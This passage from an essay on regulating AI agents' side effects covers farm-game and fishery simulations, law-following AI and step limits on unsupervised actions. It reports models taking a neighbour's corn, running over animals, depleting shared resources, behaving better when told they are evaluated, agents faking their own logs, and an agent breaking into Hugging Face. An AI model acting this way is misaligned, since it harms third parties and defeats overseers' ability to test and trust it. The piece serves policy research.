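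A general sentence about morality was enough to make most of these models spare animals, even when that meant giving something up. But the effect was easily lost. When the researchers removed four short points about how the tractor worked from the instructions, none of which mentioned animals, Sonnet 5's rate of sparing animals fell from about 18% to 3%, and Gemini's from 39% to 4%. Most commercial agents run on long operating instructions, so a sentence about outsiders could easily have less effect in practice than in a simple test.

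The models could also take corn from a neighbour's field, and all of them did. The morality instruction made no significant difference to how much they took. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that this is because the game never stopped to present the theft as a choice, as it did with the animals. A duty to weigh effects requires a model to identify an effect and then consider it, and these models were much better at considering effects when somebody had already identified them.

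Playing a farm game is very different from operating a real tractor, and many of the models described it as a game or simulation in their reasoning, so the exact rates are a poor guide to real behaviour. The comparisons between versions are more informative because every version was a game.

### Agents that share a lake

Other experiments test harm that builds up from many reasonable-looking decisions. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, created a simulation called GovSim in which five agents fish in the same lake. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish, and whatever remains at the end of each month doubles, up to that limit. The agents can therefore each take 10 tons a month, 50 in total, forever. If they each take 12, only 40 tons remain, and the lake starts the next month with 80. If the stock falls below 5 tons, fishing ends for good.

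The researchers tested 15 models on the lake and on two similar problems, a shared pasture and a river that factories pollute. The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for all 12 months in 53.3% of runs. Many of the weaker models exhausted it in the first month. Agents did better when they could talk to each other, and when they were asked to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. The maker of the circling cars would have to ask a similar question about its fleet.

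The wording of the problem also affects whether agents succeed. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), GPT-4o mini failed to preserve the fishery but succeeded when the agents had to clear away harmful rubbish instead.

Newer models still have trouble sustaining the fishery. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested eight models in a version where each agent needs 7 units of fish a round to survive. The lake can supply 50 units, more than the 35 that five agents need. But the fishery lasted all 12 rounds in only 72.5% of runs, and in 52.5% of runs it did so without any agent starving.

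Letting the agents write and vote on binding rules raised the second figure to 75%, though the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When the lake could no longer feed all five agents, rules helped very little. The agents often proposed expelling a member to save the rest but seldom voted for it. In a controlled test, the same expulsion rule passed 8% of the time when the ballot named the agent who would be expelled, and 55% when the expulsion would happen later and the ballot showed no immediate effect. As with the neighbour's corn, the agents gave more weight to an effect when they could see it.

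In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write strategies for shared-resource games, some selfish and some for the good of the group. They then simulated 512 users who copied peers whose agents earned more. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and everyone ended up worse off. This supports the earlier argument that a taxi company whose cars park could lose out to one whose cars circle. It also suggests that testing agents one at a time would miss part of the problem, since a considerate agent may not survive competition with inconsiderate ones.

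### Agents that obey the law

The law could give an agent rules to follow instead of having it measure its impact. In 2025 the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed *law-following AI*, meaning agents designed to obey the law and refuse illegal steps even when a user orders the agent to take them. The law now mostly punishes the people behind an agent after it has acted illegally. An agent that reliably followed the law would not have broken into Hugging Face, regardless of what its training had rewarded.

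Making an agent follow the law would build existing preventive limits into it, but would not add a duty to weigh side effects. Circling the block is legal, and in many places so is spreading slightly too much fertiliser. A law-following agent would do both unless legislators had already written a rule against them. Laws also leave room for judgment. An agent can check a speed limit, but judges disagree about what counts as "reasonable care".

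Developers' own written rules cover some of the harm that the law leaves out. The Model Spec, in which OpenAI describes how its models should behave, has since October 2026 listed minimising harm as one of five values, alongside faithfulness to human intent. Anthropic's constitution for Claude compares the model to a contractor who builds what clients want but follows the safety codes that protect other people. Both documents leave the model to judge how much of a customer's money to spend to save a stranger an hour, or how to price damage to a river. Each company can revise its document at any time.

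HarvestBench gives some reason to think that such general language can work, though perhaps not consistently. The comparison is imperfect because companies use these documents in training, while the models in HarvestBench only read a sentence in their instructions.

### Limiting how long an agent acts alone

In *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), IBM researcher Osogami doubts that impact measures can protect the public from the most dangerous agents. These measures work in grid worlds, where a program can observe everything. An agent on the internet sees only a small part of what it affects, and nobody can list the signs of an approaching catastrophe in advance. But the agent's actions are easy to record, so Osogami proposes regulating sequences of actions.

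Each permitted action, such as searching the web or writing a document, would be harmless by itself in normal conditions, but thousands of them together could lead to an unsafe outcome. In the simplest version of the proposal, an agent may take *T* steps in a row without human supervision if there is good evidence that all sequences of *T* − 1 steps are very safe. After that, it must stop or continue under supervision.

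A developer would give the regulator a description of the actions the agent may take alone, the maximum number of steps and how to count them, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. The regulator would then decide whether to allow the agent. This is a preventive limit, much like California's staged permits for driverless cars.

The main attraction of regulating agents by their number of steps is that an inspector can count steps without having to measure harm. Showing that the permitted sequences are safe is harder. An agent with 10 permitted actions has 10 billion possible sequences of 10 steps, so no developer could test them all. The developer would have to test a sample, which would probably miss a rare dangerous sequence. Osogami also accepts that length is only a rough guide to danger. An agent might safely sort a million files but cause a blackout with two commands to a power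 grid.

Osogami suggests the agent could keep count and shut itself down at the limit. After OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own logs in July, a regulator would probably want a separate system to keep the count. The proposal also has no solution for agents that each stay within their limit but whose effects combine by chance, as in the mild example of the circling cars.

### How a regulator could check that a system weighs anything

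With simple software, an inspector could look for the weight in the code. Even without access to the code, a regulator could find it by experiment. Take the circling car, whose owner pays $0.50 for an hour of circling while everyone else loses $10. The regulator runs the dispatch software with cheap parking and slowly raises the price. If the software switches from parking to circling at $2.50, it is giving other people's costs a weight of 0.2, because

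(2.50 − 0.50) / 10 = 0.2

Software that counted those costs in full would keep parking until the price reached $10.50.

HarvestBench similarly tested language models by varying how much fuel it took to swerve around an animal. Sonnet 5 drove over 17% of the animals when swerving used 1 unit of fuel and 38.7% when it used 8, which is roughly how a system that weighs harm to animals against fuel use should behave. GPT-5.6 Terra still spared about 95% when swerving used the most fuel. But some models drove over animals even when swerving used no fuel, which a system that consistently gave the animals any weight would not do. A single number for how much weight these models give animals would therefore be misleading.

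The same models may behave differently when they are told what an inspector wants. Telling Sonnet 5 that it was being evaluated cut its rate from 19% to 10%, and telling it that animals counted towards the score cut the rate to 0.6%. A regulator that published its test would therefore learn little about ordinary behaviour. It would need secret scenarios that resemble real work, and it should compare the results with records from actual use. It should also test the agent with the full instructions customers will use, since four lines about a tractor's controls changed the outcome.

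Proof that a developer used an impact penalty in training does not establish that the finished system weighs impact. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, a web post about the SafeLife paper, Turner now calls it a misconception that a reward specifies a system's goals. On this view, rewards shape whatever habits produce good scores in training, so an agent could learn to walk around green patterns without acquiring any general tendency to avoid damage.

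On the farm, models that spared an animal often reasoned that a moral agent would do so, but Brazilek and colleagues note that a transcript cannot show whether this reasoning is sincere. One alternative is to have the model write its strategy as a program before deployment, as Willis and colleagues did, so that a developer or inspector can read it, test it and reject it if necessary. This would suit a taxi fleet or a power grid, where the choices repeat, better than an assistant that often meets new situations.

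A regulator that can specify the behaviour it wants may not need to know what happens inside the system. It could require an agent to choose the less harmful option in 95% of secret tests where the extra cost is below a stated amount. A company could pass even if its system did not weigh harm against cost, so this would be a preventive limit. It would also protect outsiders only from the harms the regulator thought to test. An inspector who tested only for harm to animals would have approved GPT-5.6 Terra even though it took the neighbour's corn.
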